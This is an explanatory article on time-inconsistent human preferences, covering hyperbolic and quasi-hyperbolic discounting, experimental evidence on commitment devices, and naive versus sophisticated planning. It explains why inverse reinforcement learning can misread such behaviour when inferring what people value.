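# Time-inconsistent preferences and the problem of inferring human values from behaviour

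## What is time inconsistency, and what does inverse reinforcement learning assume?

Time inconsistency is the tendency to rank the same future options differently as they draw nearer, without having learned anything new about them. For example, a person may want at night to get up at six, but want to keep sleeping when six comes. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (2017), an online textbook (agentmodels.org) by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and colleagues, opens its chapter on time inconsistency with this example. Economists and psychologists have used time inconsistency to explain procrastination and addiction, as well as the precautions people take against it, such as setting an alarm or asking someone to drag them out of bed.

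The same pattern causes problems for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a branch of machine learning for inferring what someone values from their behaviour. An observer who records only what happens at six will conclude that this person likes to sleep late, and the standard methods give the observer little reason to doubt this conclusion.

A person can change their mind without being time-inconsistent. Someone who wakes with a fever and stays in bed has learned something since making their plan the night before, and that plan probably had an unspoken exception for fevers. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Strotz (1955) ruled out such cases by asking whether a person who chooses the best plan for the years ahead will stick to it if all their expectations about their future desires and means prove correct. He answered that, in general, they will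 not.

*Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018), a review of the economics, defines time inconsistency so that a change of mind caused only by news does not count. The definition compares what a person wants today for tomorrow in a given state of the world with what they want tomorrow if that state occurs, where the state includes everything relevant to the choice. Preferences are inconsistent only if the two differ for some state. For example, suppose someone plans to exercise tomorrow, but then twists an ankle and decides to rest. This change of plan is consistent if, when asked today, they would also want to rest tomorrow if they had a twisted ankle.

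A preference reversal is a single observed switch from the option a person preferred in advance to another when the time comes to choose. It is weaker evidence of time-inconsistent preferences than it seems, because a fever that nobody else noticed can cause the switch, and so can temptation. Ericson and Laibson describe models in which people choose differently on the spot than they do in advance, although their preferences stay consistent.

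Impatience is different from time inconsistency. Someone may hardly care about next year and still never change their mind about which of two later years matters more. Stating exactly how impatient a person can be without being inconsistent requires some notation.

### Three discount functions

A discount function d(t) is the weight a person gives to a reward that arrives t steps from now, with d(0) = 1. To value a stream of rewards, multiply each reward by its weight and add the results. Three forms of the function matter here.

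Exponential discounting sets d(t) = γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1, so each further step of delay reduces the value by the same fraction, however long the wait already is.

Hyperbolic discounting sets d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means a steeper curve. With k = 1 and t in days, the first day of delay halves a reward's value, while the thirty-first reduces the remaining value by only about 3%.

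Quasi-hyperbolic discounting gives successive periods the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, where δ is an ordinary exponential discount factor and β, the present bias, is an extra weight below 1 on everything that is not immediate. If β were 1, this would be exponential discounting. According to Ericson and Laibson, Phelps and Pollak first used this form in 1968 to model how one generation weighs its own welfare against that of later generations. Ericson and Laibson call the version for a single person the most common model of choice over time in behavioural economics.

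A standard way to tell these apart is to ask whether a person would rather have $100 on some date or $110 a day later. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses this question with the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + t), shown in the third row below. The other rows cover other discounters, and each cell gives the present values of the two offers.

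| Discount function | $100 today or $110 tomorrow | $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 100 against 104.50: waits | 21.46 against 22.43: waits |
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | 100 against 55: takes the $100 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁸ against 5.1 × 10⁻⁸: takes the $100 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 100 against 55: takes the $100 | 3.23 against 3.44: waits |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, δ = 0.99 | 100 against 76.23: takes the $100 | 51.78 against 56.39: waits |

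The person with γ = 0.5 is extremely impatient, valuing a hundred dollars a month away at less than a millionth of a dollar now. They are still consistent, because they choose the earlier payment whenever they are asked. The hyperbolic discounter values today's two offers exactly as that person does, and so makes the same choice, but chooses the later payment when asked about next month. That preference reverses nine days before the first payment, when both offers are worth exactly $10 to the hyperbolic discounter. From then on, they prefer the $100.

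A hyperbolic discounter's preference does not necessarily reverse on every question, though. If k were below 0.1, this discounter would choose to wait for the $110 on any day, and an observer who asked only that question would find no sign of inconsistency.

For convenience, the arithmetic treats a dollar as a unit of reward, but the theory is about how people discount pleasures and pains. Money is different, a point Ericson and Laibson trace to Frank Ramsey in 1928. Someone who can borrow and lend freely at 5% should be indifferent between £1 now and £1.05 in a year, however they feel about waiting for pleasure, because they can always swap one for the other. So although questions about dollars illustrate time inconsistency well, they are an awkward way to measure it.

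### Why only exponential discounting keeps to its plans

Strotz proved that the exponential is the only discount function under which a plan never changes merely because time passes. Under exponential discounting, the ratio of the weights on two future dates depends only on the time between them, so it stays the same as the dates get closer.

Suppose a person chooses between a reward x that arrives in t days and a larger reward y that arrives a day later. If d(t) is the discount factor for a delay of t days, they prefer x when x·d(t) is greater than y·d(t + 1), or equivalently when x/y is greater than d(t + 1)/d(t). As the days pass, t shrinks while x and y stay the same, so their preference can change only if d(t + 1)/d(t) changes with t.

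If the ratio has the same value γ at every delay, then d(1) = γ, d(2) = γ², and in general d(t) = γ^t, which is exponential discounting. If the ratio differs between two delays, then some pair of rewards has a ratio x/y between those two values, and a person offered that pair will rank it one way at the first delay and the other way at the second. So any departure from exponential discounting can cause a reversal for some pair of rewards.

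The $100 and $110 are such a pair, with a ratio of 0.909. For the hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, d(t + 1)/d(t) is 0.5 when the first payment is immediate and 31/32, or about 0.97, when it is thirty days away, and 0.909 lies between the two. For the quasi-hyperbolic discounter, the ratio is βδ at the first step and δ at all later ones, so that person changes their mind about such a pair only when the earlier reward becomes immediate.

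Strotz worked in continuous time, with a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a period, but he also gives the same argument in words. In his example, someone decides in 1956 how to divide their spending between 1957 and 1958. If the two years have the same relative importance to them in 1957 as they had in 1956, they will make the same division when they reach 1957. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, state the result for decisions taken in separate steps, and for sequences of rewards as well as single payments.

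The result holds only if the weight given to a date depends on how far away it is, not on the date itself. Strotz's example is champagne on 26 September. If he weighs it by how far off it is, the weight changes as the day approaches. But if he looks forward to it because that day is his birthday, the weight stays the same and no conflict follows.

The result also applies to people who do not overvalue the present. A planner who gives full weight to rewards within n steps and none to later ones is inconsistent, because a reward n + 1 steps away counts for nothing today and fully tomorrow. Strotz noted a reverse case, in which a person whose discount function rises with delay keeps saving for a treat and putting it off. Discount functions that fall steeply and then flatten get most of the attention because they match the complaints people make about themselves. People with inconsistent preferences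 act differently depending on whether they are naive, planning as if their future self will share today's ranking, or sophisticated, predicting the change and planning around it.

### From behaviour back to reward

IRL takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn to collect reward. The basic object is the Markov decision process (MDP), a formal description of a problem in which one choice leads to another. An MDP has states, actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In the bedroom example, one state is lying awake at six with the alarm ringing, the actions are getting up and switching it off, and the next state is either being in the kitchen or being asleep again.

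A reward function assigns each state and action a number representing how much the agent values it. Economists and the agentmodels.org book call this utility. The agent is assumed to care about the total over time, usually with exponential discounting, so an unpleasant action can still be best if it leads to enough reward later.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It includes more than an everyday plan because it covers even the states the agent hopes never to reach. If a hiker takes the long way round to avoid a slippery slope, their policy still specifies what they would do on the slope.

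People do not always take the best action, so most work adds softmax choice, also called Boltzmann rationality. The agent picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(α·Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking a. The parameter α sets how reliably the agent chooses the best action. At α = 0 every action is equally likely, and as α grows the agent comes close to always choosing the best one. If getting up is worth one unit more than sleeping, the agent gets up 73% of the time at α = 1 and 99.3% of the time at α = 5.

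Under this rule, worse mistakes are rarer, so a softmax hiker may dawdle on a safe path but will seldom walk off a cliff. When there are only two actions, the probability of choosing the worse one is never above one half, whatever the value of α.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses reinforcement learning, which derives a policy from rewards. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell wanted to teach machines skills by showing them an expert, and to find out what reward a natural system is pursuing. They immediately encountered a problem that IRL still faces, that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because no action can then be a mistake. Ng and Russell chose among the possible reward functions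 using heuristics that favour those under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin.

Skalse and Abate distinguish between using inverse reinforcement learning to imitate a person and using it to learn the person's preferences. The inferred reward need not be the person's real one for imitation, as long as the machine performs well. But if the aim is to learn preferences, a wrong reward function is a failure even when it reproduces everything the person did.

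Every such method needs a behavioural model, an assumed rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. IRL runs that rule backwards. The Bayesian form makes the step explicit. The observer starts with a prior probability P(R) for each candidate reward function R, uses the behavioural model to compute how probable the observed actions would be if R were true, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R)

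Suppose an observer starts with even odds on two hypotheses about the sleeper. The first is that the person values getting up one unit more than sleeping, and the second is that they value sleeping one unit more than getting up. If the behavioural model is softmax with α = 1, a morning in bed has probability 0.27 under the first hypothesis and 0.73 under the second, so each one multiplies the odds in favour of the second by about 2.7. After five mornings in bed, the observer is 99.3% sure that the person prefers sleeping, but the calculation leaves out the alarms the person set on the five nights before.

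### Random errors and systematic ones

The inference about the sleeper is correct Bayesian reasoning from an assumption about how people make mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent chooses optimally except for ["random noise"](#), as Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman describe in their 2016 paper.

 

Evans and colleagues object that human mistakes have more structure than independent random errors. If the same bias repeatedly stops someone from choosing an option they prefer, an observer who treats each failure as a separate error will conclude that they don't prefer it.

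Softmax is simple and mathematically tractable, and psychologists have tested it against human choices. The agentmodels.org book, which uses it throughout, says that random error may be a good description of throwing a ball or locating a distant sound. Models of this kind are also flexible, because the observer can posit any reward function and, in richer versions, any initial beliefs. Much behaviour that seems irrational makes sense for someone who is misinformed or has unusual tastes.

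The book's counterexample is a smoker named Fred. He smokes every day, but he has tried several times to quit and still wants to. He knows what smoking does to his health and, from experience, what the cravings are like when he stops.

False beliefs do not explain Fred's behaviour well. A rational agent changes a belief in response to an observation, and the agentmodels.org book questions what observation would make Fred believe that smoking is worth it for as long as the craving lasts. The craving changes what he wants without giving him any new information about cigarettes.

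Random error does not explain Fred's smoking any better. If abstaining is worth more to him, softmax gives smoking a probability of at most one half each day, and thirty days of smoking in a row a probability of at most about one in a billion. The observer could conclude that Fred prefers to smoke, but would then have to treat the nicotine patches and the cigarettes he throws away as accidents. The observer could also set α close to zero, but this predicts that Fred will smoke on about half of all days and behave just as haphazardly in the rest of his life, whereas anyone who knows him can predict what he will do tomorrow.

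Hyperbolic discounting can explain both why Fred smokes and why he resolves not to, with a single reward function and no noise. Suppose a cigarette brings a reward of 10 at once and −30 ten steps later, with d(t) = 1/(1 + t). When the cigarette is in his hand, it is worth 10 − 30/11, or about 7.3, so he smokes it. Thirty steps ahead, it is worth 10/31 − 30/41, or about −0.4, so he resolves to refuse it. The numbers are only illustrative, and the example leaves open whether his resolution or his smoking is the better guide to what he values. It does show why, as Evans and colleagues point out, a model may predict the behaviour of someone who smokes every day and regrets it, and still fail to identify what that person values.

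## How often do people abandon their own plans, and why?

Economists have found real people much like Fred, the invented smoker. In field experiments, students stay up past bedtimes they chose themselves, and labourers give up part of a day's pay to make their own drinking more expensive. People change their minds often about snacks and tedious work, but much less often about payments of money. Researchers disagree about the cause. People who abandon a plan may want something different now, may have misjudged the options when they planned, or may have become less patient about everything.

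### Students who set their own bedtimes

*Why Don't We Sleep Enough?* (Avery, Giuntella and Jiao, 2022) tracked the sleep of 508 students in Oxford and Pittsburgh with wristbands for 8 or 15 weeks. Over 90% of the students said their ideal night was longer than seven hours, but only 43% were sleeping between seven and nine. In the last wave, 82% of the students who had gone to bed later than their ideal time said they had some regrets about it.

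On the Monday of each treatment week, students in the treatment group set themselves a bedtime between 10 p.m. and 1 a.m. and a sleep length between seven and nine hours for Monday to Thursday nights. In the main version, they gained £2.50 or $3.75 for each night they met both targets and lost the same amount for each night they didn't. All targets paid the same, so a student who cared only about the money would choose the easiest, 1 a.m. and seven hours. About 60% chose something stricter at least once in the three treatment weeks, but they missed their stricter bedtimes 55% of the time and their stricter sleep lengths 56% of the time. On about a third of nights, these students lost a reward that they would have earned with the easiest targets, which cost them roughly $10 a week.

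These figures come close to the rate at which people abandon their own plans, but they overstate it, because the wristband recorded a failure whenever a student was not asleep in time, even if they were lying awake in the dark or had an essay to finish. Still, the students' time diaries suggest that much of the lost sleep was by choice. When money depended on their sleep, the only activity that clearly changed was screen time, which fell by about 40 minutes.

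Avery and colleagues also sent the Monday questionnaire at random times between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m. Students who received it before noon were 8.6 percentage points more likely to choose a target bedtime before 1 a.m. Because the timing was random, differences in character or workload are unlikely to explain this. The early group was further from the coming night but also closer to the previous one, and some of them had just got up, still tired. Morning tiredness may matter more than how soon night was coming, because the targets also covered Thursday night, which was days away at any hour on Monday.

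Many students also overestimated how much they would sleep. In the last wave, students were rewarded for accurately predicting their average sleep over the next two weeks. They predicted 7.5 hours a night and averaged 6.9. Students who chose stricter targets generally slept better during the treatment weeks, but Avery and colleagues found no such benefit among those who overestimated their sleep. The researchers describe the students as partially sophisticated, meaning that many knew they would be tempted to stay up but underestimated how often they would give in.

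### Paying to stay sober

Some of the strongest evidence that people try to restrain their later selves comes from Chennai, India. For *Alcohol and Self-Control*, Schilbach (2019) recruited 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers who reported having three to nine standard drinks a day. For three weeks, the drivers came to an office every evening except Sunday, took a breath test and answered questions about their work and drinking.

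Schilbach assigned the drivers to different pay schemes at random. Some received a flat 90 rupees a visit, about $1.50. Others received 60 rupees, plus another 60 if a breath test showed no alcohol. The rest tried this sobriety pay for three days and then chose, one week at a time, between keeping it and taking a flat sum. Choosing sobriety pay over a larger flat sum is more informative than choosing it over 90 rupees, which proves little because a man who expects to arrive sober more than half the time can expect to earn more than 90 from sobriety pay.

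| Flat sum offered instead | What a driver gives up by keeping the sobriety pay | Share who kept the sobriety pay |
|---|---|---|
| 120 rupees | Nothing on sober days, 60 rupees on other days | About half |
| 150 rupees | 30 rupees on sober days, 90 rupees on other days | About a third |

The drivers earned about 300 rupees a day, so those who turned down 150 rupees gave up at least a tenth of a day's income at every visit. A man who arrived sober half the time would give up an average of 60 rupees a visit, or a fifth of a day's income. In Becker and Murphy's economic model of addiction, the addict correctly weighs the future harm of the habit and never changes their mind about it. Schilbach points out that such a person would not pay to make their own drinking more expensive.

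The sobriety pay raised the share of men who arrived sober by 13 percentage points, or about a third. But it hardly changed how much they drank overall, because they mostly moved their drinking to later in the day. Schilbach paid only for sobriety up to the evening visit, so the experiment cannot show whether the men would have paid to drink less altogether.

All the drivers could save money at the office and earn a bonus of 10% or 20% at the end, and those on sobriety pay saved over 50% more a day than those on flat pay. Schilbach also gave half of the men, chosen at random, a savings box that they could not open until the study ended. The locked box raised savings only among men without sobriety pay. Schilbach favours the interpretation that alcohol itself causes present bias. If so, a person's β depends partly on their state, such as whether they have been drinking.

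These results come from a selected group. Schilbach screened for heavy drinkers, and only 29% of the men approached on the street reached the main part of the study. He also notes that the drivers were more willing to restrict themselves than people in most studies of smoking, exercise or saving.

### Money, snacks and tedious work

Most laboratory experiments on time inconsistency have used payments of money. *Judging Experimental Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency* (Sprenger, 2015) reviewed them and concluded that people show little inconsistency, on average, when later payments are as convenient and reliable as immediate ones. Reliability matters because distrust of later payments can look exactly like present bias. A participant who thinks any later payment has a 90% chance of arriving will multiply all future payments by 0.9 and leave today's alone, just as someone with a present bias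 of β = 0.9 would.

Money has other drawbacks besides Ramsey's point about borrowing and lending. People don't usually spend an experimental payment as soon as they receive it, and experimenters rarely know what else they are spending that week. A participant who takes $20 today instead of $22 next week may simply have a bill to pay.

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by using things that people consume on the spot. According to Sprenger, people have shown time inconsistency in choices about snacks, films, café rewards and irritating noises. In the snack experiment, by Read and Van Leeuwen (1998), participants chose a snack at least a week ahead, and the experimenters then surprised them with a chance to choose again. They tended to pick something healthy in advance and something unhealthy when the time came.

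Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) compared money with effort, asking people to divide tedious work between dates in advance and then to divide it again when the work was due. Sprenger's review reports limited inconsistency for money in that experiment and much more for effort. Carvalho, Meier and Wang found the same contrast when they let people choose the timing of survey questions. We would expect this contrast if present bias concerns pleasures and pains, as the theory says, because people can't use financial markets to move tedious work between dates as they can with money.

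A low estimate of present bias from a money experiment is therefore weak evidence that the same people keep their resolutions about drinking or bedtime. But Sprenger notes that measures based on money are sometimes closely linked to behaviour outside the laboratory.

### When patience itself changes

Sprenger also objects that few experiments observe anyone changing their mind. In most, participants make all their choices on one day, some between near payments and some between distant ones, as in the choice between $100 and $110. The results therefore show only whether people are less patient about the near payments. To conclude that they will change their minds when the distant payments draw near, the experimenter has to assume that they will discount in the same way then as they do now.

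*Remote Experiments in Trust and Time* (Wiegand, 2026) describes a test of that assumption, which Wiegand ran with Michael Kuhn and Steven Holloway. They asked 153 University of Oregon students, up to seven times over 12 weeks, to choose between 242 tickets in a later draw for $300 and various numbers of tickets in an earlier draw. A student who valued 230 early tickets as much as the 242 later ones had a discount factor of 230/242, or 0.95.

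Three answers are enough to locate the source of an inconsistency. Let *a* be the discount factor a student reveals in week 0 for an immediate draw against one eight weeks later. Let *b* be the discount factor they reveal on the same day for a draw in week 2 against one in week 10. Then in week 2 the student answers that second question again, now that its earlier draw has become immediate, and reveals *c*. Since *b* and *c* concern the same two draws, any difference between them is time inconsistency, and it has two parts:

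b − c = (b − a) + (a − c)

The part b − a compares two answers from the same day and shows how much it matters that a draw is immediate, which is what β is meant to measure. The part a − c compares answers to the same question, "now or in eight weeks?", asked two weeks apart, and shows how much less patient the student has become in general.

When Wiegand assumed that general patience stays constant, the students appeared to have a small but statistically clear present bias, with a β of about 0.97. When Wiegand separated present bias from changes in general patience, the changes in patience accounted for 72% of the inconsistency in the sample. On any one day, making the early draw immediate hardly affected the students' answers, but the average discount factor for the same pair of draws fell by 0.006 between choosing in advance and choosing on the day.

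An analyst could mistake a change in someone's discount factor for present bias. Suppose a woman discounts exponentially at every moment, but her weekly discount factor falls from 0.99 in week 0 to 0.98 in week 2. When she plans in week 0, she multiplies a reward's value by 0.980 for a two-week wait starting in week 2, but in week 2 she multiplies it by 0.960. The analyst who compares these numbers will conclude that β is 0.98, although she gives no special weight to immediate rewards. Strotz's proof that exponential discounters keep to their plans does not cover her, because it assumes that a person uses the same discount function on every date.

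The stakes in this experiment were tiny. Each ticket had a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning $300, so all 242 tickets were worth about 73 cents. Over the 12 weeks, the average discount factor for a two-week wait fell from 0.969 to 0.941, a change worth about two cents. Only 79 students completed all seven surveys, and Wiegand suggests that the drift may be specific to this group and period, or a side effect of answering the same questions repeatedly. The 72% figure is therefore a poor guide to drinking or sleep. But other researchers have found the same problem. Wiegand reports that in an experiment by Halevy (2015), between 32% and 56% of participants made choices that the usual models of time inconsistency cannot explain.

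Why a person abandons a plan affects whether holding them to it helps. If they reverse only when a reward becomes immediate, holding them to the plan serves a preference they consistently have while the reward is distant. But if their patience is changing over time, it may bind them to a preference they no longer have, however distant the reward is.

### Mistakes in valuing delayed money

In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) tested whether people would look like hyperbolic discounters even if they had nothing to wait for. They gave 500 participants ordinary questions about delayed payments and matching questions called atemporal mirrors. In a mirror, a participant might have to say how much they would accept instead of $50 after it has shrunk by 4% twelve times. The correct value is $30.64, and anyone who misjudges it can lose money. The experimenters pay immediately,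 so impatience cannot affect the answer.

The participants undervalued amounts that shrank a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times, which is the hyperbolic pattern. A person who cannot do the calculation and settles for a middling guess would make both errors. $50 is worth $48 after shrinking once and $1.62 after shrinking 84 times, so a guess between the two is too low for the first and too high for the second. When Enke and colleagues fitted the quasi-hyperbolic model to the mirror questions, they estimated β at 0.85. In an ordinary experiment, researchers would take that as strong evidence of present bias.

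People's answers to the mirrors had a correlation of 0.34 with their own answers to the questions about real delays. In other experiments, participants who were confident they had chosen well discounted almost exponentially, and most of the hyperbolic pattern came from those with doubts. Participants' choices also became more hyperbolic when Enke and colleagues described the payments or delays with algebraic expressions that took more work to understand.

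This weakens the evidence from a common type of experiment, in which researchers infer present bias from how steeply a person's valuations fall as the delay grows. Enke and colleagues found that researchers can avoid the problem by moving both payments into the future by the same interval and seeing whether people become more willing to wait, which is how Wiegand measured b − a. Arithmetic mistakes also have little to do with the student who watches another episode at 1 a.m. or the driver who pays to arrive sober, because neither is calculating the present value of a sum of money.

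### Patient people with poor foresight

People can also misjudge the future without doing any arithmetic. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2017) model someone who cares about the future exactly as much as the present but cannot foresee it clearly. They compare this person to a driver who thinks a pothole ahead is shallow and finds out too late that it is deep. The driver's mistake does not show indifference to an impact two seconds away.

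In the model, a person imagines a reward that is t days away and whose true value is u. What they imagine is a signal s, equal to u plus random noise, and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay, as σ_ε²·t. They also know from experience that rewards of this kind have an average value μ and a variance σ_u². Bayes' rule tells them to rely less on their imagination the noisier it is, so their best estimate is:

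estimate of u = μ + D(t)·(s − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + αt) and α = σ_ε²/σ_u²

If the average value μ is zero, the estimates of many such people will average u/(1 + αt), which is the formula for hyperbolic discounting with α in place of k. So on average they will reverse their choices as hyperbolic discounters do, even though none of them discounts at all.

Some people reverse their choices because they learn something as the rewards get closer. Their preferences never change, so they are not time-inconsistent. An observer who saw only their choices could easily miss this, because a person can begin to imagine the future more clearly without anyone else noticing.

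Gabaix and Laibson use the model to predict that people will look more patient when they have more experience of a choice, more time to think about it or fewer distractions. They cite an experiment by Blanchard and Hayden in which monkeys discounted rewards by about 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but hardly at all in a similar task resembling a search for food.

Late bedtimes are hard to explain by poor foresight alone. Students have had thousands of nights to learn how a late bedtime feels the next morning, so they should be able to foresee it. But they may have learned less than one would expect, since nearly half of those who averaged under seven hours overestimated their usual sleep by at least half an hour. Gabaix and Laibson say that poor foresight exists alongside present bias.

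The model also predicts that its patient people will have no use for commitment devices, which are arrangements made in advance that remove or penalise a later choice. These people know they will see their options more clearly later, so a restriction would only stop them from using what they learn.

### Does wanting a restriction settle the matter?

A person who pays to restrict their own later choices seems to expect a conflict with their future self. But wanting this kind of commitment is an imperfect test for time inconsistency, because people with consistent preferences can want it and people with inconsistent preferences may not. Ericson and Laibson classify theories by whether a person's preferences are consistent and whether they want commitment, and find theories for all four combinations. The table gives one example of each.

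| | Wants to restrict later choices | Has no wish to |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences change with time | A present-biased person who foresees the change | A present-biased person who does not |
| Preferences stay the same | Someone who finds temptation unpleasant to resist | A patient person with poor foresight |

Someone may keep biscuits out of the house because they dislike having to resist them all evening, even if they would succeed. Their preference is the same in the shop as at home.

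Some people accept restrictions in real markets when offered them. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a Philippine bank to design a savings account that blocked withdrawals until the client reached a chosen date or amount. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and offered the account to 710 of them at random, of whom 202 (28.4%) opened one. Sprenger cites this among the studies that link a wish for commitment to how people's patience varies with delay.

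But a locked account also protects money from other people. *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, Innovations for Poverty Action's summary of the research, reports on married women with little bargaining power at home. When the bank offered them an account of their own, they spent 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances. Some of these women may have wanted to keep their savings from their husbands rather than from their future selves.

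People who would accept a restriction for free often refuse it when it costs money. In the effort experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, over half of the participants accepted a limit on their later choices when it was free, but only 9% did when it cost 25 cents, according to Schilbach. Avery and colleagues offered some students a contract that kept the usual reward for success but added a fine for each missed target, and only 7% took it. Besides the rickshaw drivers, Schilbach mentions one exception, in Kenya, where the vast majority of a sample of dairy farmers accepted a 15% lower price for their milk in return for less frequent payments.

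Carrera and co-authors (2022) give a reason to distrust especially those offers that are free or cheap. According to Avery and colleagues' summary, people with consistent preferences may still accept a commitment contract because they are unsure what it is worth to them or think the experimenter wants them to. Suppose a restriction would leave everyone $1 worse off, but people misjudge its value by a random amount with a standard deviation of $2. About 31% of them will accept it when it is free, although none of them benefits. At a price of $5, only about one in a thousand will.

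By this standard, the 28% who opened the Philippine account and the 60% who set themselves stricter bedtimes are weaker evidence than they seem. Avery and colleagues partly address this by asking students who had chosen stricter targets for their reasons. Of those who replied, 92% said they wanted to motivate themselves and only 2% said they wanted to please the researchers. The Chennai result is harder to explain as noise, because the drivers had tried the sobriety pay before they chose it, they gave up a meaningful share of their income, and fewer than 7% in any week gave contradictory answers.

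A refusal to pay for a restriction on future choices also doesn't show that someone's preferences are consistent. A present-biased person who expects to behave well tomorrow sees no need for a restriction, and one who is unsure about next week's schedule may want to stay flexible. According to Sprenger, differences in people's inconsistency explained only about 5% of the variation in their demand for commitment in Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger's data. An observer who looks for alarms and locked accounts will therefore miss many people whose preferences change.

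People may also choose a restriction that doesn't suit them. Avery and colleagues cite evidence that commitment devices can leave people worse off unless they understand their own weaknesses well. In a later trial in the Philippines, reported in *When Commitment Fails*, clients could choose the penalty they would pay for missing a regular savings deposit. Clients offered this choice saved far more in the bank on average, but that average could include people who chose a penalty and then had to pay it.

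### Changed circumstances and late finishes

Ordinary events are another rival explanation. An unexpected bill can make a patient person take money now, and Sprenger reports that researchers in Mali found a link between such expenses and measured patience. Carvalho, Meier and Wang found that the usual signs of inconsistency depend on how close people are to payday. However, Meier and Sprenger found only limited correlations between changes in people's finances and changes in their measured preferences.

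Surprises alone are unlikely to explain errors that mostly go in one direction. On average, students slept more than half an hour a night less than they had predicted. If their forecasts had been accurate on average, some would have slept more than they predicted and others less, and the differences would have roughly cancelled out. The students may have wanted different things when night came, or they may have been too optimistic about their workload.

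Procrastination can have many different causes. In *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, Chebolu and Dayan (2024) studied records of 173 psychology students who had to take part in seven hours of research within a 16-week semester. Some students finished early, some worked steadily and others left most of the hours to the end. Chebolu and Dayan modelled the task as a Markov decision process and simulated students with different motives to see which motives would produce these patterns.

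One simulated student discounts exponentially, by 10% a week, and receives the reward for finishing only at the end of the semester. Working early means making the effort sooner without getting the reward sooner, so the student plans from the start to work late in the semester. This plan can leave too little time to finish, but the student never abandons it.

Another student discounts future effort more steeply than future rewards, and keeps postponing the work. Suppose finishing a task brings an immediate reward of 10 and costs 5 in effort, and that the student multiplies rewards by 0.9 and effort by 0.5 for each week of delay. The net value of the task then depends on when they plan to do it:

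| When the student plans to do the task | Reward | Effort | Net value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| In one week | 9 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| In two weeks | 8.1 | 1.25 | 6.85 |
| In three weeks | 7.29 | 0.63 | 6.67 |

The best plan is to do it in two weeks. But after two weeks the same table applies, so the best plan is to wait two more. The student sincerely intends to start each time, but may not start until the deadline is too close to wait any longer. In Chebolu and Dayan's simulation, which used these two discount factors, the student planned in week 0 to start in week 2, and by week 2 planned to start in week 4.

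A third simulated student does not discount at all, but waits for an interesting study, which has only a 5% chance of appearing in any week. If none appears, they do the work near the end. Making this student less patient removes the delay, because they then prefer to get the credit for a dull study now.

All three can produce the late finishes in the records, though only the student who keeps postponing has time-inconsistent preferences. Chebolu and Dayan compared the overall shapes of the patterns and did not fit the models to individual students, so they cannot say how common each cause is. They suggest experiments that would help separate the causes. Rewarding students as soon as they finish would remove the exponential discounter's reason to wait, and offering only dull studies would remove any reason to hold out for a better one. If students still delayed under both conditions, inconsistent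 discounting would be a more likely cause, though some might have forgotten.

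## How does a person with changing preferences plan?

A discount function describes how much weight a person gives to a later reward, but it does not determine what they will do when one choice leads to another. The value of a step taken now depends on the steps that follow, so the person has to predict their own later choices. Two people with the same preferences can make different predictions. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, note that such people solve different maximisation problems whenever their preferences are time-inconsistent.

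Skalse and Abate illustrate the difficulty with a gym. Suppose someone discounts a reward t steps away by a factor of 1/(1 + t). Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step after that are worth 30. The person can also go home at either point, for a reward of 0. Before joining, they value joining and exercising at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they prefer that plan to going home. But once they have joined, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1 and would rather go home.

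What they actually do depends on how they plan:

| Planner | Expects, at the front desk | Does | Value of this outcome, judged from the front desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | To exercise after joining | Joins, then goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | To go home after joining | Goes home at once | 0 |
| Resolute | To exercise after joining | Joins and exercises | 1 |

The naive planner pays for a gym membership and doesn't use it. The sophisticated planner saves the fee but misses the exercise they wanted their later self to do. The resolute planner exercises despite preferring to leave by then, and so gets the outcome that looked best at the start.

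Suppose the gym also offered a contract that fined members 2 for leaving without exercising. Going home after joining would then be worth −2 and exercising −1, so anyone who signed would exercise. A sophisticated planner would pay almost 1 for this contract. A naive planner would pay nothing, because they expect to exercise anyway.

"Time Inconsistency I", a chapter of the agentmodels.org book, compares the conflict between a person's present and later selves to a conflict between generations. When commitment devices are available, the self who plans does better by being sophisticated, but the later selves do better if the planner is naive, because a naive planner doesn't restrict their choices.

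### One recursion, two predictions

An agent that does not discount can value an action by adding its immediate utility to the expected value of whatever comes next. Evans and colleagues extend this to hyperbolic discounters with a single extra variable, the delay d:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

Here d is the number of steps the agent is looking ahead of the present, not the discount function d(t). U(s, a) is the utility of taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the agent expects to take there. E is an average over the possible next states and actions. Each further step into the imagined future raises d by one, so successive utilities get the weights 1, 1/(1 + k), 1/(1 + 2k) and so on, until the agent reaches a final state.

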